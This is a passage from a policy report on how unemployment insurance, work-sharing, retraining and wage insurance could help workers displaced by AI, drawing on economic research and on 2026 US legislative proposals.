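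Anyone can explain away a null result by saying it is too early to see an effect. That explanation should become harder to defend as people use AI more, provided somebody collects the right data.

The most useful addition would be a regular survey of hours of AI use in each occupation, alongside employment figures for the same occupations. Meng and Chen had to infer those hours from an exposure score, and their conclusion could change if the inference is wrong. Employers would also have to report work that AI does without an employee, which surveys of workers miss. Larger samples would help only up to a point, because much of the uncertainty comes from occupations growing or shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI.

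Denmark's official payroll records include occupations, which is why Humlum and Vestergaard could follow individuals into new jobs. The American employer records that the Census Bureau uses to study young workers list only the industry. If they also listed occupations, researchers could check whether the 19 per cent gap in one company's payroll data exists across the whole economy. They could also follow graduates by subject, and displaced workers by former occupation, to see who took a lower-paid job or stopped looking.

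A recession would provide another test if researchers had already recorded which firms use AI. Young people in the industries now exposed to AI also fell behind in 2001 and 2008–2009, so a similar fall in the next downturn would prove little. The evidence would be stronger if firms that use AI cut more jobs than similar firms that don't, and then failed to rehire when sales recovered. Researchers should choose the firms and the comparison beforehand so that nobody can adjust the test to fit the result.

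Meng and Chen's method also gives a rough idea of when a null result would become convincing. Suppose the share of working time spent with AI doubles, each hour with AI still saves about 22 minutes, and the employment data are as precise as they are now. If exposed occupations still showed no relative loss of jobs, the upper bound would fall from 0.39 to about 0.20, which means employers could have turned at most slightly more than half of the time savings into job cuts.

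## Unemployment insurance and shorter hours

Americans who lose a job to AI claim the same unemployment insurance as people laid off for any other reason. It pays part of their former wage for a limited time while they look for another job. The design dates from the Depression, when most of the unemployed were waiting for their old kind of work to come back.

### How the insurance works

Britain introduced the first compulsory national unemployment insurance scheme in 1911, and Wisconsin passed the first American state law in 1932. The Social Security Act of 1935 pushed the other states to follow by taxing employers' payrolls and waiving 90 per cent of the tax if their state ran an approved scheme. Employers in a state that refused would have paid the full tax to the federal government, while the state's unemployed got nothing. By 1937 every state had a scheme.

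The same arrangement survives today. The federal tax is 6 per cent of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $420 a year, and the credit brings it down to $42. Each state charges its own tax to pay for regular benefits, and an employer's rate rises if many of its former workers claim. This makes layoffs a little more expensive but also gives employers a reason to dispute claims.

Unemployment insurance in the United States is meant to replace part of workers' lost wages and to steady the economy in recessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2016). To qualify, people must have earned enough in a base period, usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. They must also have lost their job through no fault of their own and be looking for work. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks, and people in states with high unemployment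 may get another 13 or 20 weeks.

### How high benefits should be

Someone with an income can turn down a poor job offer or search less hard. Economists call such a change in behaviour moral hazard. In 1978 the economist Martin Baily worked out how to weigh its cost against the value of the insurance, and Raj Chetty showed in 2006 that the same rule holds under much more general assumptions. A government should raise benefits until the value of steadier consumption equals the cost of longer search:

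γ × (Δc / c) = ε

Here Δc / c is the proportion by which people's consumption falls when they lose a job, and γ is risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. ε is the percentage by which time out of work rises when benefits rise by 1 per cent. A stricter version divides ε by the share of workers who have jobs, but this makes little difference when that share is about 96 per cent.

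If consumption falls by 10 per cent and γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 20 per cent more to an unemployed person than to the workers whose taxes pay for it. If ε is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in benefits raises their total cost by about 1.5 per cent, because the payments are larger and people draw them for longer. Taxpayers spend $1.50 to provide insurance worth $1.20, so benefits are too high. If consumption fell by 30 per cent instead, the same dollar would be worth $1.60 and benefits would be too low.

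Jonathan Gruber estimated the left side of the formula in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (1997). He found that Americans who lost their jobs would cut their food spending by about 22 per cent if they had no benefits. Each 10-point increase in the replacement rate, the benefit as a share of the previous wage, reduced that cut by about 2.7 points. A fairly typical published estimate of the right side is 0.5, but this may be too high. *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (2024), a review by Jonathan Cohen and Peter Ganong, found that statistically significant results were eight times as likely to be published as other results. Correcting for this halved the average estimate.

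The table combines Gruber's figures with the formula to give the best replacement rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | If ε is 0.5 | If ε is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% |
| 3 | 21% | 52% |
| 4 | 37% | 60% |

American unemployment benefits replace roughly 40 per cent of wages, and economists still dispute the estimates needed to judge whether that is too much or too little. Food is an imperfect guide to overall consumption, since people cut other things first. Chetty attributed about 60 per cent of the effect of benefits on job search to people who would otherwise have had to take the first job available because they had run out of cash, so longer searches are not always a sign of idleness.

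The evidence is clearer about how long benefits should last. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that spending dropped by about 6 per cent when people lost their jobs, then by another 12 per cent when their benefits ran out. They calculated that extra weeks of benefits do about four times as much to steady consumption as larger weekly payments. Long search also does less harm when jobs are scarce. If ten payroll clerks apply for one vacancy, a clerk who searches harder mostly takes the job from one of the other nine.

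### Short benefits for long losses

Displaced workers often don't return to their normal income after a spell of unemployment, although the Baily-Chetty rule assumes that they will. Benefits that replace 40 per cent of wages for 26 weeks come to a fifth of a year's pay, whereas the men whom Davis and von Wachter followed lost between 1.4 and 2.8 years' pay over two decades. The benefits would have covered between a seventh and a fourteenth of that loss. They also stop when a worker takes a new job, however little it pays, and wage insurance is meant to fill that gap.

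Longer unemployment benefits might help people hold out for better jobs, but the gain seems tiny. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised pay in the next job by 0.5 per cent. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found that longer benefits slightly lowered pay in the next job, apparently because people who had been out of work longer got worse offers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that unemployment insurance was not designed to retrain people or handle large, prolonged disruption.

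Many unemployed Americans receive no unemployment benefits. In 2025 more than 7 million were unemployed, but only about 1.9 million a week claimed regular state benefits. The average payment was between $450 and $500 a week, and a typical claimant drew it for about 15 weeks. Benefits vary widely by state. Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in all, while a well-paid worker in Massachusetts could get over $1,000 a week for 26 weeks.

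The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for better benefits, says that most jobless workers are not eligible. Some resigned or worked for themselves, and others earned too little in the base period. In a 2022 government survey, only about a quarter of unemployed people who had worked in the past year had applied for benefits, and over half of the rest thought they didn't qualify. Others have used up their benefits. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) puts the number of long-term unemployed Americans at 2 million. Official statistics define them as people out of work for at least 27 weeks, one week longer than regular benefits last. At November's unemployment rate, they are nearly three in ten of the unemployed.

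Most other countries cover a smaller share of their unemployed. The International Labour Organization's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* estimates that 16.7 per cent of the world's unemployed receive a cash benefit. In poor countries, most people work informally and no employer pays contributions for them.

AI worsens an old gap in unemployment insurance. The insurance pays people who lose a job, but the evidence on young Americans points to reduced hiring. A graduate who would have been hired as a junior programmer in 2021 but can't find a post in 2026 can't claim, because they have no former employer and no earnings in the base period used to determine eligibility. Casselman (2026) reports in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* that labour experts think the system is unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk from AI.

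### Senator Wyden's bill

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft reform on 23 October 2026. Three other Democrats, including the party's leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, sponsored it with him. The draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), adds to the conditions that a state's scheme must meet for federal approval, so it relies on the same tax credit as the 1935 act. States would have until January 2028 to comply with these minimum standards:

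- Benefits must be available for at least 26 weeks.
- The weekly benefit must be at least 75 per cent of average weekly pay in the claimant's best quarter, up to the state's maximum.
- That maximum must be at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage.
- A state may not refuse people just because they want part-time work, if they are seeking 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever is less.
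- The base period must include the most recent completed quarter, at least for people who would not qualify otherwise.
- People who earned too little because of illness or caring for a relative may count at least another year of earlier earnings.

Under the bill, a Florida payroll clerk who earned $1,000 a week would get $750 a week for up to 26 weeks, or up to $19,500, compared with the $3,300 available in 2025. The bill would replace a smaller share of pay for high earners, including workers in many of the occupations most exposed to AI. If the state's maximum weekly benefit were $850, a software developer who earned $2,500 a week would get about a third of her pay.

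The bill would also cover people whom the present system leaves out. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a jobseeker's allowance for those who would otherwise "fall through the cracks", including gig workers. Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) describes an earlier version of the reform, which set the allowance at $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks, and opened it to people entering the labour force for the first time. If the new bill does the same, the allowance will be the part that matters most to graduates who can't find a first job.

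Under the bill, the number of extra weeks of benefits depends on the unemployment rate. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) also describes a doubling to 52 weeks. The 2025 version instead added up to 52 weeks to the regular 26, for a total of 78. It offered 13 extra weeks at 5.5 per cent unemployment, 26 at 6.5 per cent and 39 at 7.5 per cent. It also offered 13 extra weeks if the national rate had risen half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average in the previous year.

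### When one occupation collapses

These triggers suit a recession, but technology may destroy an occupation without causing one. Manning and Aguirre count 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants in the United States. If AI eliminated all of those jobs evenly over three years, and each person took six months to find other work, about 280,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would raise the national unemployment rate from 4.0 to less than 4.2 per cent. No trigger in the 2025 version would come close to operating, so a secretary who needed a year to find work would lose her benefit after six months.

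If all 1.7 million lost their jobs in the same month, the unemployment rate would jump to about 5 per cent. The half-point rule would then provide 13 extra weeks of benefits, but these would lapse after about a year, when the rate would be compared with the new, higher level. For the rate to reach 8.5 per cent, over 7.5 million more people would have to be unemployed. Since 1945 it has been that high only in the slumps of the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, 2009–2011 and 2020. A carpenter laid off in such a slump could get three times as many weeks as the secretary, even though the carpenter's trade will probably recover. Her state might reach a trigger by itself if it had an unusual number of office jobs, but secretaries are spread across the country.

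Wyden's bill includes a separate programme, Transition Wages, for people displaced by AI who retrain. Blake mentions up to 26 additional weeks, and also a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a simpler bill proposed by New Jersey legislators, which would give workers displaced by AI 26 more weeks of benefit, whatever the unemployment rate, and require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off 25 or more people because of AI.

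If benefits depend on the cause of a layoff, someone has to establish that cause. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An employer who would have to give 90 days' notice has a reason to call the layoffs a reorganisation. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that a separate AI programme would have trouble defining eligibility and might need Congress to keep renewing it. The playbook recommends better insurance for people who lose a job for any reason.

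A state could extend unemployment benefits when vacancies in a claimant's occupation fall, without having to determine the cause. For example, it could give secretaries extra weeks of benefits whenever vacancies for them had fallen by a third over two years, whether because of AI, imports or a change in office habits. This would not require a large administrative change, because states have had to estimate since 1993 which claimants are likely to run out of benefits. The main drawback is that longer benefits might encourage some secretaries to wait for jobs that are not coming back.

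### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), so Blake's October warning about a Republican Finance Committee will no longer apply after January. Wyden, who will have to reintroduce the bill, is in line to chair the committee. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any that pass. His administration has instead proposed a stricter federal rule that would require claimants to search for more jobs each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026).

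Some Republicans have supported narrower reforms. Five were among the original co-sponsors of a bill by Wyden and the Republican Mike Crapo to prevent fraud and make benefits easier to claim (Senate Finance Committee, 2024). Even that bill did not become law. Committees will likely hold hearings, and Congress may make a few changes to access, but the full set of national standards probably won't pass until there is a president who wants it or a recession that frightens both parties.

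### Denmark, Sweden and union-run insurance

Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, and in return the unemployed can claim up to 90 per cent of their former pay for two years, though a cap limits someone on an average wage to about half. The state also spends heavily on programmes to help the unemployed find work and expects them to take part. Danes join an unemployment insurance fund voluntarily, and most funds have links to a union. Graduates who join on finishing a qualifying course can claim for up to a year without ever having held a job, whereas the American system excludes them.

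Sweden tries to reach people before they become unemployed. Under agreements between employers and unions, companies pay a small percentage of their payroll into job security councils. The council for private-sector office staff dates from 1974. When a company announces redundancies, a council adviser starts working with the affected staff during their notice period, helping them assess their skills and approach employers. Some councils also top up benefits for older workers. The OECD's *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) reported that more than 85 per cent of displaced workers found a new job within a year, though many of them would have found work without an adviser. The councils do little for people on short temporary contracts or people who have never had a job.

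Antoine Bertheau and colleagues compared seven European countries in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023). Displaced workers lost the least earnings in Denmark and Sweden, and about three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because fewer southern Europeans found another job. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of benefits, since the Nordic countries also had stronger demand for labour and better-educated workers, but it counts against the fear that generous benefits leave displaced people permanently idle. Neither Denmark nor Sweden has yet had to cope with the collapse of several related office occupations at once, when employment advisers would have fewer jobs to suggest.

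In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, the American political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes giving unions a similar role in the United States. Workers could choose between their state's insurance fund and one run by a certified union or other worker organisation. Their payroll contributions and federal subsidies would go to the fund they chose, which would pay benefits, arrange training and match members with jobs. He hopes that contact with the funds would also persuade people to join unions, whose share of the workforce has fallen from about a third to a tenth. At least half of voters supported the proposal after hearing arguments on both sides, according to a poll by Blue Rose Research and the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published his paper.

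Swedish experience supports his point about membership. After the government sharply raised the fees for union-linked funds in 2007, the share of workers in unions dropped from 77 per cent in 2006 to 71 per cent in 2008. The government had tied the fees to unemployment among each fund's members, which exposed a weakness of occupational funds. If a fund covers 100,000 office workers and pays each unemployed member $15,000 a year, the cost for each member in work is about $460 when 3 per cent are unemployed and about $2,650 when 15 per cent are. The higher cost gives members with safe jobs a strong reason to leave. Hertel-Fernandez would solve this problem for the funds by having the state transfer enough money to cover their benefits, which spreads the cost over other employers and workers. His proposal would not by itself help people with no work history, and he says it should come with wider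 reforms to close such gaps.

### Sharing the work

Keynes suggested spreading the remaining work over more people. Governments do this in recessions through short-time work schemes, the best known of which is Germany's *Kurzarbeit*. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each take home €3,000 a month, and its orders drop by a fifth. If it dismissed 20 of them, the state would pay each one 60 per cent of their take-home pay in unemployment benefit, or €36,000 a month in total. If it instead cut everyone's hours by a fifth, each worker would lose €600 a month and the state would replace 60 per cent of that, or €360, which also comes to €36,000 a month. The state spends the same amount, but nobody loses a job and the firm still has its trained staff when orders return.

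Short-time work schemes save jobs, at least for a while. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italian firms that used such a scheme during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis cut hours heavily and kept many more people on the payroll. But the employment gain vanished soon after the support ended, and the firms that used the scheme tended to be unproductive. Where the downturn lasted, the scheme slowed the movement of workers to more productive employers. Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that the French scheme of 2008–2009 saved jobs cheaply at firms whose sales had collapsed, while other firms took money for cuts in hours they would have made anyway.

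If the German firm needs a fifth less labour because of new software rather than a drop in orders, the lost hours never come back. The subsidy then has to continue indefinitely, or the 20 people lose their jobs when it ends, older and no better prepared for other work. A few months of short time could still be useful if they trained for something else on their days off. Short time would not help a new graduate, because a firm that is already cutting its staff's hours has no reason to recruit.

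Permanent legal limits on hours avoid the subsidy, but their record on employment is poor. France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000. If the amount of work had stayed the same, firms would have needed about 11 per cent more people. But most employees kept their weekly pay, which raised the hourly cost of labour by the same proportion before any state subsidy. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found no significant gain in employment, though more people took second jobs. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that an earlier French cut, from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, caused between 2 and 4 per cent of affected workers to lose their jobs. Mikal Skuterud found no job gains from Quebec's move from 44 hours to 40 in the late 1990s.

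Portugal fared better after making the same cut in 1996, as Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours found that fewer of the affected workers lost their jobs. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions in Europe* (2023), by Cyprien Batut, Andrea Garnero and Alessandro Tondini, covers five national reforms and finds no significant effect on employment. Shorter hours therefore need not destroy jobs, but for a law on hours to create them, workers must accept lower weekly pay or productivity must rise enough to cover the difference.

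Technological displacement makes that bargain harder because it affects some occupations much more than others. A shorter week for nurses does not create work that a payroll clerk can do. If payroll departments need 60 per cent fewer hours and share the remainder equally, each clerk works 16 hours a week instead of 40. That is close to the 15-hour week Keynes envisaged, but at the old hourly rate each clerk earns only 40 per cent of their former pay.

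## Retraining and wage insurance

A payroll clerk who loses her job to software can learn another occupation or take a job that pays less. Retraining programmes pay for a course and usually support her while she takes it. Wage insurance tops up her pay for a limited time if her new job pays less than the old one. The United States has paid for retraining since 1962 but has tried wage insurance only on a small scale, so economists know much more about retraining.

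### The laws of 1962

American unemployment averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961, and many people blamed automation. In February 1962 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that the great domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation was "replacing men". A month later he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for courses and gave trainees an allowance, roughly equal to unemployment benefit, for up to 52 weeks. Its supporters intended it mainly for experienced workers whose skills had lost their value.

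The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 set up a federal programme meant mainly to retrain American workers displaced by automation. By 1966 unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent, and most of those workers had found jobs without the programme. Officials redirected it towards poor and young people, and Congress replaced it in 1973. In *Estimating the Effect of Training Programs on Earnings* (1978), Orley Ashenfelter used Social Security records to follow people who began training in early 1964. He estimated that training at first raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year, but about half of that gain disappeared within five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year and kept it. A factory worker then earned about $5,500 a year, so the gains were useful but modest.

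Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in October 1962 out of fear of imports. Kennedy wanted the power to cut tariffs, and he argued that workers hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". Workers could get up to 75 per cent of their old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training. But they had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that 26 groups applied in the first six years and officials approved none.

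### How few workers TAA reached

Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 the government approved nearly 700,000 workers. The Reagan administration then cut the allowances and approved fewer than 15 per cent of claims in 1981 and 1982, down from 81 per cent in 1980. Applications dropped so far that one expert thought many workers believed the programme had ended.

In its later form, TAA also covered people whose plant had moved abroad and people at firms that supplied or bought from an affected plant. Workers or their representatives petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether foreign competition had caused the layoffs. If the investigator certified the plant, everyone laid off there during a set period could get free training and, as long as they stayed in training, up to three years of extended unemployment benefits.

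Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which trade unions came to call "burial insurance", covered about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. The programme spent a fair amount on each person it reached, about $20,700 in 2021 ($441 million for 21,286 people), according to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). But workers had to know about the programme, file a petition and wait, sometimes for months or years, and workers replaced by machines did not qualify.

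TAA lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not renew it. It still serves people approved before then, and the second Trump administration has proposed closing it altogether.

### What retraining does for earnings

The effect of retraining is hard to measure because people who take a course differ from those who don't. Someone who signs up for two years of training may be unusually determined, or may have no other prospects. The research company Mathematica tried to correct for this by matching TAA participants to similar people who had claimed only unemployment benefits. Its 2012 evaluation found that after four years participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, but had not made up for the time they spent out of work. It estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, excluding any benefit from making free trade more acceptable. The timing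 put participants at a disadvantage, since many finished their courses during the Great Recession, while the comparison group had looked for work earlier.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, made a better comparison by using the fact that petitions were assigned almost at random to Department of Labor investigators, some of whom were much more lenient than others. As an invented example, suppose a lenient investigator approves 70 of every 100 petitions and a strict one approves 50 of 100 very similar ones. Over the next ten years, workers whose cases went to the lenient investigator earn $10,000 more on average. Only 20 in every 100 got a different decision, so approval must have been worth about $50,000 to each of them. This holds as long as the choice of investigator affected earnings only through the decision.

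Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers and found an earnings gain of about $50,000 over ten years. Trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they studied. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest came from working more. In places with high unemployment, approved workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area for work and 28 points more likely to change industry.

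By the tenth year, however, the trainees were earning no more than the others. The gains faded only in states with short courses, and Hyman suspects that the skills those courses taught went out of date. TAA spent about $10,000 a year on a trainee's course and $15,000 a year on extended benefits, or $50,000 over two years. Hyman estimates an annual return on the whole investment of between 0 and 9.1 per cent. He regards this as a lower bound, because many approved workers never took up the benefits, which lowers the average gain. But his estimate leaves out the possibility that some employers laid off more people because they knew TAA would support them.

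Mathematica's four-year window would have missed much of what Hyman measured, because a course costs trainees money before it raises their earnings. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found the same delay across many countries. Their 2010 meta-analysis, which statistically combined 97 evaluations, concluded that training often looks ineffective in the short term but has positive effects later. A larger version, *What Works?* (2018), drew on more than 200 studies and found that training raised the share of participants in work by about 2 percentage points in the first year after a programme and by between 6 and 7 points after that. The gains were smaller for older workers, and long-serving displaced workers are often in their forties or fifties. Many of the studies were not randomised.

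A large trial of ordinary American job training was less encouraging. Under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal programme at the time, local job centres offered displaced and low-income workers advice and, if they qualified, money for a course. Mathematica randomly assigned applicants in 28 areas to different levels of help. Thirty months later, one-to-one help from staff had raised earnings, but access to training money had not. Many people without that money had found a course some other way, so the groups' training differed less than planned. Thirty months may also have been too short to show an effect. Still, the result provides little support for giving displaced workers a voucher and leaving them to choose a course.

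### Training for a particular industry

The best results come from sectoral training, which prepares people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four sets of randomised trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that these programmes raised earnings by roughly 12 to 34 per cent. Project QUEST in San Antonio, Texas, trained people mainly for health care, and they were still earning about $5,000 a year more than the control group nine years later. Year Up, which gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and a six-month internship, raised earnings by about $7,000 a year.

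The successful programmes work with employers to choose the occupation and teach a skill that people can prove with a certificate. Trainees also get practice for things like interviews, help with problems such as childcare, and help finding a job at the end. Most of the extra earnings came from moving people into better-paid occupations, not just from getting more of them into work.

They also choose their trainees carefully. In WorkAdvance, a trial with four providers in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma, only about one applicant in five got through the tests and interviews. The trial randomised people after this screening, so it measures the effect of training only on those who passed, and those screened out might have gained much less. Even among those who passed, results varied by provider. Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for computer support jobs, raised second-year earnings by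 about a quarter, while another New York provider, which trained people to clean up contaminated sites, made no clear difference.

Most of the people in these trials were young or had low earnings. A course that moves someone from a $12-an-hour shop job to an $18-an-hour hospital job raises their pay by half. The same course would leave a 50-year-old claims manager who used to earn $40 an hour with less than half her old pay. Sectoral training therefore looks better suited to graduates and other young people who can't get a first job than to many of those who lose a long-held one.

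A good programme is also hard to copy. Year Up cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half of that in return for interns. Few cities have enough such employers for a programme ten times as large. If a town's hospitals need 50 technicians and a college trains 300, most of the trainees will end up in other work or take jobs that other people would have got. In a French experiment with help for young job-seekers, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found that participants' gains came partly at the expense of similar people outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. AI adds another problem, because an occupation has to last long enough to repay the cost of the course. AI can now do part of the computer support work that Per Scholas taught so successfully.

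Some of the companies developing AI are paying for new attempts at retraining. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that a nonprofit called RAISE US started in June 2026 with more than $500 million to try out training and incentives with employers and the states of Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. At Year Up's cost per person, $500 million would train about 18,000 people. Manning and Aguirre counted 6.1 million Americans in occupations with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt, so the money is enough to test ideas but would retrain only a small fraction of those who might need it.

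### How wage insurance works

American wage insurance began as a pilot in 2002 and became a fuller part of TAA in 2009. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, and workers did not have to train. It had three main limits:

- the worker had to be at least 50 when starting the new job
- the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year
- total payments could not exceed $10,000

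Suppose a 52-year-old woman who earned $48,000 a year takes a new job at $36,000. The programme pays her half of the $12,000 gap, which is $6,000 a year, or $500 a month. Over two years that would come to $12,000, but she reaches the $10,000 cap after 20 months. Her income before tax is $42,000 in the first year, $40,000 in the second and $36,000 after that.

The two years begin when she starts the new job or when her regular unemployment benefit runs out, whichever comes first. If her benefit ends after six months and she finds the job after twelve, she has 18 months left and collects $9,000. The table shows how the limits affect other workers over 50 who find jobs quickly.

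| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap for two years | What the programme pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $44,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $48,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| $48,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| $90,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 | nothing |

About 85 per cent of recipients never reached the cap, and the average payment was about $5,600. The income limit would matter more for workers displaced by AI, because many exposed occupations are well paid. The scheme also falls far short of covering the lasting losses that displaced workers suffer. If the woman in the example stays at $36,000 until she is 67, she loses $180,000 in wages and receives $10,000 from the scheme. The payments mainly encourage workers to return to work soon, before a long gap leads employers to offer them less.

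### Workers just above and below 50

Workers laid off at 50 could claim wage insurance immediately, but similar workers laid off at 49 could not. Hyman, Kovak and Leive used this age rule to measure the effect of wage insurance. They linked Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petitions to Census Bureau records of 76,500 workers, from about 1,000 firms, who lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and some people then stop working, which complicates the comparison. Hyman and colleagues therefore looked at firms whose petitions the government had rejected, where nobody could claim wage insurance. Two years after losing their jobs, workers just over 50 at those firms were 7.7 percentage points less likely to be employed than workers just under 50. At the approved firms, they were 8.8 points more likely to be employed. The 16.5-point difference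 is the estimated effect of being eligible for wage insurance.

Nearly half of that estimate depends on the rejected firms being a fair comparison. Evidence from age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance stays the same, suggests that they are. Employment at the approved firms drops at that age by about as much as it did at 50 in the rejected firms.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the probability of being employed by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect disappeared by the fourth year because most ineligible workers had found jobs by then. Eligible workers spent about three months less out of work after the layoff. Over four years, they earned $18,260 more than the $68,630 they would otherwise have earned, not counting the insurance payments. About two thirds of the gain came from spending more time employed.

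Hyman and colleagues calculate that the scheme more than pays for itself. They estimate that it costs about $3,100 per eligible worker ($2,970 in payments and $149 in administration) and returns $10,818 to the government within four years. Slightly more than half of that return is unemployment benefit the government no longer has to pay, and the rest is income tax on the extra earnings. Few programmes for adults do this well. By the same method, TAA training gives workers benefits worth $2.70 for each dollar of net public cost, and most estimates for unemployment insurance are between 40 cents and $1.

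The effect is large enough to deserve some suspicion. About half of eligible workers used any TAA service, and at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who did received wage insurance, so probably no more than one eligible worker in eight got a payment. For employment to rise by up to 17 percentage points, the offer must also have changed the behaviour of many people who never claimed. That is possible, because the offer may lead someone to search harder and find a job at their old wage, so that they need no payment. The study also concentrates on firms where take-up was likely to be high. But the job-search model that Hyman and colleagues built to check their results predicted that eligibility would shorten the time out of work by only about half as much as they had measured. The model's figure is within the measured effect's margin of error.

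A wage insurance scheme outside TAA might save the government less. TAA's extended benefits could last for years, but regular benefits usually end after 26 weeks, so getting someone into work in month 15 instead of month 18 would save no benefit payments. The tax receipts alone, about $5,000 per eligible worker, would still cover the assumed cost. If the true gain in earnings were half the estimate, the receipts would not cover that cost unless the wage insurance payments were also smaller than Hyman and colleagues assumed, as the low take-up suggests.

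### Canada, Germany and the risk of bad matches

Earlier experiments abroad were disappointing. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered a random group of displaced workers in five cities 75 per cent of the gap between their old and new pay for two years. This was more generous than the American scheme, but few people took part and the effects were modest. To qualify, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. In the American study, more than 40 per cent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than that and would have missed the Canadian deadline.

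Germany offered workers aged 50 or over half of the gap between their old and new wages in the first year and 30 per cent in the second. They had to apply before starting the new job, and many had not heard of the scheme by then. Researchers sent some of them information, which raised awareness but hardly increased claims. So few people took part that the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the scheme worked, and related German studies found little effect. The two programmes show that a sensible incentive achieves little if people don't know about it or can't meet its deadlines and paperwork requirements, but they are weaker evidence about wage insurance itself.

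Wage insurance could also encourage people to take the wrong job. Suppose the woman who used to earn $48,000 can start at $36,000 today or wait two months for a job at $40,000 that suits her better. Without insurance, the first job pays her $4,000 a year less. With insurance, the difference in the first year is only $2,000, so she is more likely to take the first job. Once the payments end, she earns $4,000 a year less than she might have.

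Hyman and colleagues found little evidence that wage insurance leads workers to take worse jobs. Eligible workers' first jobs paid slightly more than other workers' first jobs, at firms of similar quality, and they stayed at least as long. Willingness to accept worse offers may have reduced their pay while shorter searches raised it. However, the margin of error for the pay estimate includes a cut of about 10 per cent, and the workers studied were about 50. A 30-year-old who takes a dead-end job for the subsidy could face the consequences for 35 years, and nobody has tested American wage insurance on workers of that age.

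Wage insurance made no difference to how many people changed industry or moved to another county, though some supporters had hoped it would move people out of declining industries. Training did better on this measure, since the approved workers in Hyman's study were more likely to do both. A worker in her thirties whose whole occupation is disappearing may need a course, while someone ten years from retirement may do better to take an available job and the wage top-up.

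### What a wider scheme would cost

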